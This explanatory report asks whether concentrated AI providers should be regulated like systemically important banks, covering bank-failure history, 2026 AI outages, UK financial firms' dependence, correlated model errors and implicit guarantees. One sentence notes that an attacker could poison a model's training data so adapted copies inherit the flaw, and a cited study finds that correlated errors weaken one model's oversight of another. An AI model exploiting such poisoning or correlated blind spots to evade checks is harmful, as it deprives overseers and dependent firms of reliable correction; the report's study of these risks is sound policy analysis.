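# Systemically important banks as a model for regulating concentrated AI providers

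## What is a systemically important bank, and why are AI companies compared to one?

A systemically important bank is one whose failure could seriously damage the financial system and the wider economy. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have publicly named such banks and held them to stricter rules than other banks. AI providers are companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI models and supply them to others. A few of them now supply most of the advanced AI that other businesses depend on, and researchers, joined by 2026 by some officials and investors, have asked whether those few should be treated similarly. The comparison needs explaining because AI providers don't hold people's savings.

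### Why a bank's failure hurts outsiders

A bank takes deposits from people with money to spare, pools them and lends to people who need it, as Gobat explains in *Banks*. Many depositors can ask for their money back at short notice, while a borrower may have thirty years to repay. Banks fund most of their lending with other people's money and only a small share with capital, which comes from the bank's owners and absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. At the end of 1983 Continental Illinois, then one of the largest banks in the United States, had about $1.8 billion of capital against $40.7 billion of assets, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits and deals with failing banks. Losing a twentieth of those assets would have used up all of the bank's capital.

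This arrangement makes banks vulnerable to runs. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015) explained that those who withdraw first are more likely to get their money, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to hurry. A sound bank can fail because enough people think it will. A run on one bank can also make creditors nervous about similar banks.

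A bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. Other banks may lose money they had in it. A bank short of cash sells its assets quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets that others hold. If the failed bank dominated part of a market, competitors may struggle to take over its business, and the companies that relied on it have trouble getting credit. Some economists therefore think the dangerous firms are those that handle most of the activity in a key market, whatever their size.

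### From Continental Illinois to the rescues of 2008

Continental Illinois had grown fast by lending to companies and had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Illinois law barred Continental from opening branches, so it had few ordinary depositors and relied on large lenders in the money markets. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of what it owed. In May 1984, amid rumors that the bank was failing, the large lenders withdrew their money, mostly by electronic transfer, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days.

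The FDIC responded by promising to protect every creditor, although deposit insurance officially stopped at $100,000. It later took 80 percent ownership of the parent company. The rescue spared the creditors, but the shareholders lost their investment and the top managers lost their jobs, which is why the FDIC has suggested that "too big to liquidate" would describe the policy better.

Continental is the founding case of too big to fail, but nobody has settled whether its collapse would have brought down other banks. Almost 2,300 banks had funds in Continental. The FDIC calculated that 66 of them had more than their entire capital there, and that another 113 had between half and all of it. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that these figures overstated the exposure because they ignored the insured part of the deposits and whatever the banks would have recovered from Continental's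 assets. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, replied that he had never said all of those banks would fail. He thought the small ones would have lost more than $1 billion between them, enough to make a number of them fail, and that their money would have been frozen during a long liquidation. Researchers have since looked in other banks' share prices for signs that investors feared contagion, and Federal Reserve History describes what they found as mixed but generally weak.

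The phrase "too big to fail" came out of the congressional hearings, where the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, admitted that regulators had no way to manage the failure of the largest ones. Congressman Stewart McKinney answered, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." People have used the phrase ever since for a firm they expect the government to rescue because its collapse would hurt everyone else.

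Economists call that expectation an implicit guarantee, because no law promises that the state will step in. Creditors who rely on it stop watching the firm closely and may lend to it more cheaply than to its competitors. It also creates moral hazard, since the firm has a reason to take more risk when it keeps the gains and the public bears the worst losses. Before 2008, US officials tried to contain this problem by staying vague about whom they would save, hoping that creditors would be cautious. In 1991, Congress also told the FDIC to deal with each failed bank in the cheapest way, but left an exception for risks to the whole system.

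In March 2008, according to Weinberg's *Support for Specific Institutions*, the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to ease the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan Chase. In September another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy after finding neither a buyer nor a comparable rescue. The next day a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that it could no longer pay investors the usual dollar a share, and investors pulled out of many similar funds. That same day the Federal Reserve gave AIG, an insurance company, a credit line that the FDIC puts at $85 billion. In November the government took on the risk of unusually large losses in a $306 billion pool of Citigroup's assets.

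Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG were not commercial banks, so the laws that followed use a broader term, systemically important financial institution (SIFI). The category has also included insurers and the lending arm of General Electric. Regulators had already extended the idea well beyond deposit-taking before anyone proposed applying it to technology.

### Rules for each bank, and rules for the system

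In 2006, two years before the financial collapse, 99 percent of insured American institutions met or exceeded the highest regulatory capital standard. Supervisors had checked the banks one by one and found them healthy. *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) calls this approach microprudential, meaning that it aims to keep individual institutions from failing. A macroprudential approach aims to protect the financial system as a whole.

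Actions that protect one bank can harm the banking system. A bank that sells risky assets after a loss is behaving prudently, but if every bank sells the same assets in the same week, prices collapse and all of them are worse off. A supervisor who looks at one balance sheet at a time can also miss a common exposure, which is a dependence shared by many firms, so that one fault hits all of them at once. In 2008 the common exposure was to mortgages. AIG, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch all had losses on mortgage-related assets or on insurance written against them.

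The crisis led to four regulatory tools, introduced through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in the United States and through international agreements. Designation officially names a firm as systemically important, which brings stricter rules. A capital surcharge is extra capital a bank must hold because its failure would harm others. A stress test checks whether a firm would survive a severe but plausible scenario. A resolution plan, also called a living will, sets out how to close or restructure a failed firm while its essential services continue. Banks on the yearly international list must hold the surcharge and are called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs.

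*The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) disputes the conventional wisdom that these tools shifted regulation from single banks to the whole system. This dispute matters for anyone who wants to copy the approach in another industry.

### Three ways an AI provider could be systemically important

An AI company can cause widespread harm most directly by cutting off customers who cannot work without it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that a company can deny customers access to its model whenever it chooses, which could be catastrophic for businesses built on that model. It might do so if it has begun to compete with them. The harm depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully customers could replace the supplier. Similarly, regulators feared the failure of Continental Illinois partly because the bank provided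 services to hundreds of smaller banks. But an AI provider can cut customers off even while it is solvent, through a technical outage or a business decision.

A second possibility is that the service keeps running but the model is faulty. Vipra and Korinek imagine companies using adapted versions of a single model in customer service, advertising, design and manufacturing. If the model has learned gender stereotypes about who buys what, companies that rely on its forecasts will make too much of some goods and too little of others, and they may not notice until the effects show up across the economy. An attacker could get a similar result by tampering with the model's training data, since the adapted versions can inherit the flaw. In both cases, customers go wrong together because they use the same model, not because problems spread from one customer to another, so the risk is closer to the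 banks' shared mortgage holdings than to a bank run.

The remaining way is financial, because the provider's debts and investments tie it to lenders, suppliers and shareholders who would suffer if it failed. Soyantar (2025), in *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks*, argues that the leading AI, chip and cloud companies are now one another's customers, suppliers and part-owners, so a loss of confidence in one could spread to all of them. She cites about $75 billion of bonds issued by large technology companies and investment spending that takes up to 94 percent of the cash from their operations. These figures show that a lot of money is at stake, but the argument is incomplete because Soyantar, an investment banker writing an opinion piece, does not estimate who would lose how much if an AI provider defaulted.

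The three risks are worth separating because a company can pose one without posing another. A provider with no debt could still halt thousands of businesses if its service failed. If a heavily indebted provider failed but its customers could switch to a competitor's models in an afternoon, the harm would fall mostly on its lenders.

### How the comparison arose

People applied the phrase "systemically important" to technology before anyone had worked out what it would mean there. A 2017 World Economic Forum report used the term "systemically important techs", which one of its authors later described as a deliberate play on words.

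Öhman and Aggarwal (2020) turned the comparison into a proposal in *What if Facebook goes down?*. They thought Facebook was highly unlikely to go bankrupt for the foreseeable future, and worried more that it might one day close its main platform because the platform was no longer profitable. By then, users in rich markets might have moved on while others still depended on it. They give the example of Laos, where Facebook had in effect become the web. The regions that depend on Facebook most are often the ones that earn it least, so the company can lose its reason to keep the service open while the public still needs it. They also describe something like a bank run. A social network becomes less valuable to each user as others leave, so an exodus can start suddenly and accelerate.

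Öhman and Aggarwal proposed a category of "systemically important technological institutions", with rules borrowed from the regimes for large financial firms, critical infrastructure and public utilities. Such a company would have to plan for its own failure. Insolvency proceedings would be fast-tracked, and a regulator could order the company to keep essential services such as messaging or user groups running, or to help move them to another provider. They grant that the analogy with finance has "evident limitations" and leave the details to others.

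*Systemically Important Technology*, which the legal scholars Werbach and Zaring summarized on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2022, proposes that regulators designate particular technology firms as systemically important. It also proposes a council of agencies to watch for risks across the sector, modeled on the one Dodd-Frank created for finance. Their best evidence comes from RAND researchers, who used companies' disclosures about their major customers to model the effects of a 1 percent fall in a firm's revenue. Amazon produced the largest loss to the economy, $77 billion, but GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, produced the largest loss relative to its own revenue. The model is rough, and Werbach and Zaring acknowledge its limits, but it suggests that a list of the biggest firms would miss some of the important ones.

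According to Soyantar's summary, Ram Mohan and Muralidhar argued in 2023 that Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google resemble too-big-to-fail institutions and need a resolution capacity like the one for banks.

The same year, Vipra and Korinek applied the idea to foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. Their paper is mainly about competition. Training a leading model costs a great deal and running it costs little, so the biggest supplier has the lowest average cost and the market tends toward one firm or a few. They want regulators to keep the market open to new entrants and to hold the leading companies to standards like those for public utilities.

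Vipra and Korinek compare AI developers with banks only briefly, in a few paragraphs near the end of their paper. Large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks, and Vipra and Korinek suggest that developers of the most advanced models could have to invest in safety research in proportion to theirs. Unlike capital, however, money already spent on research can't absorb losses after something goes wrong. Banks must also publish information about themselves, and AI developers could likewise have to disclose basic facts about a model, its evaluation results and the precautions taken. They could also have to give researchers wider access to the model than commercial customers get.

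### What concentration did for banking, and to it

Banking offers two lessons about having only a few large firms, and they point in different directions.

Concentration made the banking system more fragile, partly because it left fewer acceptable buyers for a failing bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* (2017) traces the too-big-to-fail policy to the 1972 bailout of the Bank of the Commonwealth in Detroit. Regulators preferred to sell a failing bank to a healthy one, but Michigan law kept out buyers from other states, and the three largest banks in Detroit already held 77 percent of the city's deposits. Selling Commonwealth to one of them would have concentrated the market more than regulators would accept, so the FDIC bailed it out. Congress later removed the restrictions on interstate banking, which widened the pool of buyers for a while,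 until mergers shrank it again. By 2016 the four largest American banks held 45 percent of the country's commercial banking assets, about the same share as the four largest banks in Michigan held within that state in 1971. The rescues added to the problem, because the mergers of 2008 made the largest surviving banks even larger.

Small banks can also get into trouble in large numbers. More than 1,600 banks closed or needed help from the FDIC between 1980 and 1994, and most were much smaller than Continental.

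Concentration in banking also gave regulators a short list of firms to supervise. In 2015 the international list of systemically important banks had 30 names, eight of them American. Vipra and Korinek report that AI safety researchers likewise argue that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. The argument also appears in the dispute over nonproliferation, the policy of keeping the most capable models in few hands to prevent misuse. Vipra and Korinek weigh this argument against the risk that a few rich companies will build more powerful models sooner and gain more influence over their regulators.

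Continental Illinois is a caution here too, because its supervisors knew which bank to watch and still did not make it change. After Penn Square failed in 1982, according to an account that the FDIC cites, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker advised Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. The directors refused. Isaac remembered them warning that the step would ruin the bank and that the regulators would be blamed. The regulators took no formal action, and one reason Isaac gave was that the bank was so large that nobody knew what would happen if they forced the change.

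## Would the failure of a major AI provider spread as a bank failure does?

The failure of a major AI provider would mostly not spread as a bank failure does. A failing bank harms other banks that have lent to it, own the same assets or rely on the same nervous creditors. An AI provider's failure would affect all its customers directly and at once, and much of the harm would end with them. The severity would depend on how quickly they could find another supplier and whether other suppliers' models share the same faults.

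### How distress spread in September 2008

When Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, its petition listed about $639 billion of assets and $613 billion of debts, so on paper it could pay everyone. But it had borrowed much of its money for very short periods, some of it overnight, and its lenders had started a run by refusing to renew the loans.

Lehman's creditors who had not withdrawn their money in time took losses. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, only a little over 1 percent of its assets, but the loss left it unable to pay investors a dollar a share. Over the following days investors pulled about $300 billion out of similar funds, including funds that held no Lehman debt. Those funds were major buyers of the short-term debt that ordinary companies issue to pay wages and suppliers, so companies that had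 never dealt with Lehman had trouble borrowing.

Direct losses on Lehman's debts did less damage than people had feared. Investors had sold each other a great deal of insurance against a Lehman default, and some estimates put the payouts at hundreds of billions of dollars. When the clearing company DTCC settled the contracts on its books in October 2008, the payments came to about $5.2 billion.

Forced sales can do more harm, because they affect firms that have no claim on the failed one. Take a bank with $100 of assets, $95 of debt and $5 of capital. If its assets lose 2 percent of their value, it has $98 of assets and $3 of capital. To get capital back to 5 percent of assets without raising new money, it has to shrink to $60 of assets, which means selling $38 worth, more than a third of what it owns. If many banks own the same assets, their sales push the price down again, which forces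 more sales.

AIG shows how the channels combine. It had sold insurance on mortgage-related securities through contracts called credit default swaps. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis put this exposure at $79 billion in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), and found that AIG had neither set aside capital against its swaps nor hedged them. The contracts required AIG to provide cash as the securities lost value, and more cash if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. The agencies downgraded it on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Falling prices and falling confidence therefore drained AIG's cash at the same time, and the banks that had bought its protection risked losing it just when they needed it. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to the company.

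The loss of confidence came last and spread furthest. Banks could not tell which of their peers had losses, so they charged each other far more for three-month loans. The premium over expected overnight rates rose from about a tenth of a percentage point before the crisis began in 2007 to more than 3.5 points in October 2008.

It's hard to say how much each channel contributed, because the main failures happened at nearly the same time. The Federal Reserve prevented AIG from defaulting, so the effects of a default were never observed.

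*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) goes through a similar list of weaknesses in the financial system and examines how AI could make each one worse. It gives AIG as a warning about opacity. AIG's exposures were largely invisible even to the firms it had contracts with, which hurried to close their positions once it was in difficulty. The paper describes mechanisms but does not estimate the likelihood or size of their effects. For AI providers, the available evidence is about outages and about errors that models have in common.

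### When the service stops

AI services fail often and usually recover within hours. The tracking site IsAIDownNow logged three partial outages in one week of November 2026, in *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) and *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Simultaneous failures are rarer, but ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had trouble on the morning of September 3. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' explanations. The table adds three large failures from 2025, two of them at companies that other online services depend on.

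| Date | What failed | How long | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2025 | ChatGPT | More than 10 hours | A software update cut servers off from the network |
| October 20, 2025 | Amazon Web Services, Virginia region | About 15 hours | A fault in the system that directs traffic to a database |
| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites | About 3 hours, with full recovery after nearly 6 | An oversized configuration file |
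| September 3, 2026 | ChatGPT | 34 minutes, then a second period of errors | A routing error (first period) |
| September 3, 2026 | Claude | Part of the morning | An infrastructure issue |
| September 3, 2026 | Grok | Up to about 3.5 hours | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| November 23, 2026 | Claude | 1 hour 18 minutes | Not described |
| November 23, 2026 | ChatGPT, paid plans | 49 minutes | Not described |
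| November 25, 2026 | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 4 hours 24 minutes | Not described |

On November 23 the two services failed more than four hours apart, so anyone with access to both could have kept working. The Cloudflare failure was worse in this respect because it interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. The Amazon failure reached further, taking down the AI search company Perplexity and the apps of several British banks.

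It is unclear whether the September outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that use its data centers. Anthropic had been renting the Colossus 1 data center from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). That makes a connection plausible, but according to Xinhua, public information had not confirmed one. Outages are common (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026), but all three services rarely fail at once.

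*ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, offers another explanation. People locked out of one service may have rushed to the next and overloaded it. The post gives no proof, and OpenAI's routing error would explain ChatGPT's first failure without a rush. ChatGPT's second period of errors has no published cause, so overload is possible.

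The mechanism matters even if it played no part that day, because it is the one way an outage could spread from one AI provider to a rival. Suppose a provider that handles 60 percent of all requests goes down, and a competitor that handles 20 percent has capacity for 25 percent. If just one in ten of the stranded requests moves to the competitor, its load rises to 26 percent and it begins to fail too. The competitor can stop the spread by turning away the new users, but that leaves them without a service.

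Outage records provide little evidence of how much harm customers suffered or how quickly they switched providers. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports that users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in September, but complaints measure annoyance better than economic loss. Companies publish how long their errors lasted, but not how many customers went elsewhere. These failures also all ended within a day. Customers can get through a short outage by postponing work, but that wouldn't help if the provider closed permanently.

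### What British financial firms depend on

The best figures on dependence come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full set of questions, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. They provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, or most important to the business, up from 35 percent in 2024.

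That second figure applies to only a small share of AI systems. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that only about 7 percent of the reported systems were highly material, down from 16 percent. This implies that systems both highly material and supplied from outside made up roughly 4 percent of the total, against nearly 6 percent in 2024. Their number still rose, because firms reported more highly material systems and a larger share of them came from outside. The ten heaviest users accounted for 43 percent of all systems, so the totals reflect a few large institutions more than a typical firm. The regulators also warned that the respondents and the scope had changed between surveys, which limits comparison.

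The 53 percent figure covers suppliers of every kind, from a small company selling fraud-detection software to OpenAI, so it can't show how many important systems would stop if one AI provider failed. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three model providers made up 44 percent of all the model providers that firms named, while the top three cloud providers made up 73 percent of the cloud providers named. By 2026 the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of reported relationships. By these figures, cloud services are more concentrated than the AI models that run on them, and a cloud failure could disable several AI providers at once.

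Firms may not know what they depend on. A bank can buy from five software companies without realizing that three of them use the same model. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) makes this point about dependencies beyond a firm's direct suppliers. In the survey, 77 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, and 24 percent reported it of outside systems, while 81 percent relied on the seller's assurances and the contract. AIG's counterparties were in a similar position, since they knew their own contracts with the company but not how many others it had signed.

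Forty percent of firms rated dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63 percent expected it to be one over the next one to three years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI as deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

### One fault, many users

A faulty model could do harm for longer than an outage, since a wrong answer is harder to notice. If many lenders each misjudge borrowers in their own way, some will be too strict and others too lax, so their mistakes partly cancel. The mistakes don't cancel when the lenders all use one model and make the same mistake.

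A formula from statistics gives the size of the effect. Say N firms each face a loss from AI errors, every loss has the same variance s² (a measure of how widely it varies), and any two losses have the same correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one firm's loss tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that they move in perfect step. To get the variance of the average loss, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divide by N². The result is

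s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero. The first term, r, doesn't depend on N, so adding firms cannot reduce it.

Suppose each firm's loss has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $10 million. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss, in millions of dollars.

| Number of firms | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
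| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

With independent errors, going from 10 firms to 1,000 removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. At a correlation of 0.5, the same change removes almost nothing. The combined cost is what matters to an economy, and it grows with every firm that joins. For 100 firms, its standard deviation is $100 million if errors are independent and about $710 million if their correlation is 0.5. Microprudential supervision, which examines firms individually, would miss this difference because each firm's standard deviation is $10 million in both cases.

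Spreading the firms across several providers reduces the risk only to the extent that the providers' models make different mistakes. Let r be the correlation between the losses of two firms that use the same model, and q the correlation if they use different models. If a large number of firms divide evenly among K providers, any two of them share a provider with probability 1/K, and the variance of the average loss approaches s²[q + (r − q)/K]. With r still at 0.5 and q at 0, the standard deviation falls from $7.1 million with one provider to $3.5 million with four. If the models make similar mistakes and q is 0.3, it falls only to $5.9 million.

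### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Language models give the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using results from two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time, and less often on questions with more options.

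Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A bank that replaces one leading model with another may therefore keep many of the same weaknesses.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, finding that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce, because good models often agree by both being right. For example, two independent models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will be both right or both wrong 82 percent of the time.

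The common practice of having one model check another works less well when their errors are correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, the second is right on 90 percent of the cases that the first gets wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the second is right on only 45 percent of those cases.

These studies are limited as evidence about systemic risk because they used exam questions and a single hiring task, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Agreement on wrong answers is also different from r in the formula, which describes financial losses. Two companies can use the same model with different data, instructions and human checks, and a shared error causes no loss if somebody catches it, so benchmark results can't show how closely losses are correlated. The studies do rule out the assumption that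 q is close to zero because the companies are rivals.

A shared error might go unnoticed. According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms that completed the British survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems. Cecchetti and colleagues add that models learn poorly about events rare in their training data. If firms' models shared this weakness, it would show up in a crisis, when simultaneous errors by financial firms do the most harm.

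### How easily could customers switch?

There is a good deal of reassuring evidence that customers of a failed AI provider could switch to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models of broadly similar quality, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. Many firms already use more than one supplier, a safeguard that depositors at a failing bank in 1930 did not have. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 percent of the financial companies surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's, 35 percent Anthropic's and 15 percent those of China's DeepSeek. These shares add up to 183 percent, so the average respondent used nearly two of the four.

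Software can also make the switch automatically. A company sends its requests to a routing program, which passes them to the preferred model and tries the next one on a list if it gets an error or no answer. For a short, self-contained task such as summarizing a document, this can work within seconds.

Open-weight models also offer some protection against a provider's failure, because a company that has its own copy can keep using it after the developer has closed. Some American companies have adopted them on a large scale. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were choosing Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize ("US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", The Record). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding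 tool Cursor.

The findings are evidence that companies can change suppliers when it is profitable, but the chairs expect that removing the models later would take years. The chairs have a reason to stress this difficulty, because they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but customizing a model does make it harder to replace. Such restrictions would also make all the affected companies compete for the same alternatives at the same time. A developer's bankruptcy can't disable downloaded copies of its model, but a flaw in the original is present in every copy, and the developer can't recall them.

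The ease of switching depends mainly on what the customer has built. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can open another chatbot and carry on. It is harder to switch the model behind an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself using a company's databases and software. Its developers have tailored their instructions to one model and tested how that model behaves when a step fails. To replace the model, they have to connect the new one to the same tools, rewrite instructions that it responds to differently and repeat the tests. A regulated firm also has to vet the new supplier before sharing customer data with it. A routing program can redirect the agent's requests in a second, but that doesn't ensure the new model will handle a refund or a suspicious payment as the old one did.

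British financial firms fall between these two cases. Among those that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Forty-six percent had agents that could take actions within fixed rules, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. So for now, if an agent stops, a person can often do the work more slowly, which limits the damage. That protection will weaken if firms give agents more authority and no longer employ people who can do the work by hand.

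Firms can prepare to switch providers. According to Business Quarter, techUK recommends contracts that specify what happens if a supplier withdraws a model, and systems flexible enough for a firm to consider another provider without replacing everything. A fallback also needs reserved capacity and regular testing, because signing up with a second provider isn't enough if a bank has never run its agents on that provider's models.

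### Is there anything like a run?

In a bank run, depositors compete for a limited amount of cash, so each has a reason to withdraw before the others. Customers of an AI provider have no such reason to hurry, because those who leave use up nothing that the others need. If the service is overloaded, departures even make it faster for those who stay.

Customers of a failing AI provider would have a reason to leave early, as depositors do in a bank run. If a large provider announced that it would close next month, its customers would all need computing capacity from the same few rivals and engineers to rebuild their systems. Those who moved early would get both, and the rest would have to wait. A rumor of closure might be enough to start the rush. As customers left, the provider would lose revenue while still owing rent on its data centers, so the rumor could help cause the closure. This would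 probably take weeks or months, far longer than the run on Continental Illinois.

An AI provider can also lose its suppliers. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors about their computing agreements. As of June, either side could have ended the agreements by early November 2026. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, neither side can give notice before January 2027, and the notice period is 90 days. Short-term computing leases expose an AI provider somewhat as short-term loans exposed Lehman, because it has promised customers a continuing service on equipment it may lose. But a supplier that must give three months' notice is far less dangerous than a lender that can refuse to renew a loan the next day. Lenders to an indebted AI provider could also refuse to renew, as they can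 with any company.

When a bank fails, other banks can lose money it owes them. The rough counterpart in AI is the supply chain from cloud provider to AI provider to software company to bank, where a failure interrupts everyone further down. A failure at one AI provider doesn't normally spread to another unless it overloads the second provider or the second rents equipment from the first.

An AI provider in trouble would not spread losses to its rivals through forced sales, because it has no large holdings of assets that they also own and value at market prices. Forced sales could still occur among its customers. Cecchetti and colleagues describe investors who use similar models taking similar positions and reacting alike to the same news. If the models' output led them all to sell, prices would spiral down as they did in 2008. In the British survey, no more than 9 percent of firms expected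 to use agents within a year for a sensitive activity such as executing trades, so this danger comes mainly from people who trade on a model's recommendations.

Of the ways a bank failure spreads, loss of confidence applies best to AI providers. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that people are quick to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it err. If a serious flaw were found in one leading model, customers of the others would have reason to worry, because the evidence on correlated errors suggests that rival models may well share it. A careful bank might then switch off all of them until it had checked. Having alternative suppliers would not help in that case, and the bank would depend on whether its staff could still do the work themselves.

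## Do leading AI companies have an implicit government guarantee, as big banks had?

Unlike lenders to the biggest banks before 2008, lenders to the leading AI companies do not appear to count on a government rescue. They have been charging some of these companies more to borrow, and for some data centers they have a guarantee from a richer company. But the industry borrowed so heavily in 2026 that its losses could reach insurers, pension funds and banks. A government might let an AI company fail and still feel obliged to rescue the firms that had lent to it.

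### What an expected rescue is worth

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing over the next year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. They expect to lose 1 percent on average, so they want at least 1 percentage point more interest than a safe government bond would pay. If they think there is a 60 percent chance that the government would repay them in full, they expect to lose only 0.4 percent, and 0.4 points of extra interest is enough. A bank that owes $500 billion then saves 0.6 percent of that, or $3 billion a year.

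In symbols, take a bank with debt D and a probability p of failing. If lenders lose a share L of their money when it fails, and b is the probability of a rescue, the yearly subsidy is

D × p × L × b

This leaves out the extra return that lenders want for bearing uncertainty, and including it would usually make the subsidy larger. The state pays nothing until a bank fails, so the subsidy doesn't show up as spending in any budget.

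The same calculation shows why a guarantee encourages risk. If the bank doubles its chance of failure to 4 percent, lenders who see no chance of rescue charge another full percentage point of interest, or $5 billion a year. Lenders who see a 60 percent chance of rescue charge only another 0.4 points, or $2 billion. The bank keeps any profit from the extra risk but pays only two-fifths of the extra interest it would owe without a guarantee, and its subsidy doubles to $6 billion. A guarantee is therefore worth most when the bank is weakest, and its value may be hard to detect in a calm year.

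### How large was the banks' subsidy?

Nobody can observe what a large bank would have paid to borrow if its lenders had been sure that no rescue was coming, so economists have to estimate it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used three methods in *How Big Is the Implicit Subsidy for Banks Considered Too Important to Fail?* (2014). One compared the bond yields of large banks with those of other banks. Another used credit ratings. Agencies rate a bank once on its own strength and again with likely government support, and the IMF converted the gap between the two ratings into a difference in interest rates.

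The remaining method starts from share prices. Rescues usually protect lenders much better than shareholders, so a bank's share price reflects its risk of failure and is little affected by the guarantee. The IMF used share prices to calculate what insurance against a bank's default should cost. Where the actual insurance was cheaper, the IMF treated the difference as the value of the expected rescue.

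The IMF concluded that in 2013 global systemically important banks still saved about 0.15 percentage points on borrowing in the United States and 0.6 to 0.9 points in the euro area. It estimated the subsidy for 2011–12 at $15 billion to $70 billion a year in the United States and $90 billion to $300 billion in the euro area.

In *Large Bank Holding Companies: Expectations of Government Support* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared what large and small banks paid on their bonds at the same level of credit risk. It ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013. In all 42, large banks paid less than small ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, they paid more from 2011 to 2013.

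The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The IMF's share-price method compares a bank with a hypothetical version of itself that has no guarantee, while the GAO compared large banks with small ones. Large banks' bonds are easier to resell, which lowers their yields even without a guarantee, and investors may expect some smaller banks to be rescued too. The results also depend on timing, because the subsidy shrinks when failure looks unlikely. When the GAO put crisis levels of credit risk into its models for the later years, most of the models again showed an advantage for large banks.

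In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Berndt, Duffie and Zhu studied how lenders' expectations of a rescue changed after Lehman's bankruptcy. They compared what the largest American banks paid to borrow before and after it, at the same risk of insolvency. These prices can't establish how likely lenders thought a rescue was in either period, but an estimate for one period implies an estimate for the other. If lenders put the chance of a rescue at 60 percent before Lehman's bankruptcy, they put it at roughly 20 percent afterward. In the example above, that change doubles the bank's extra interest from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

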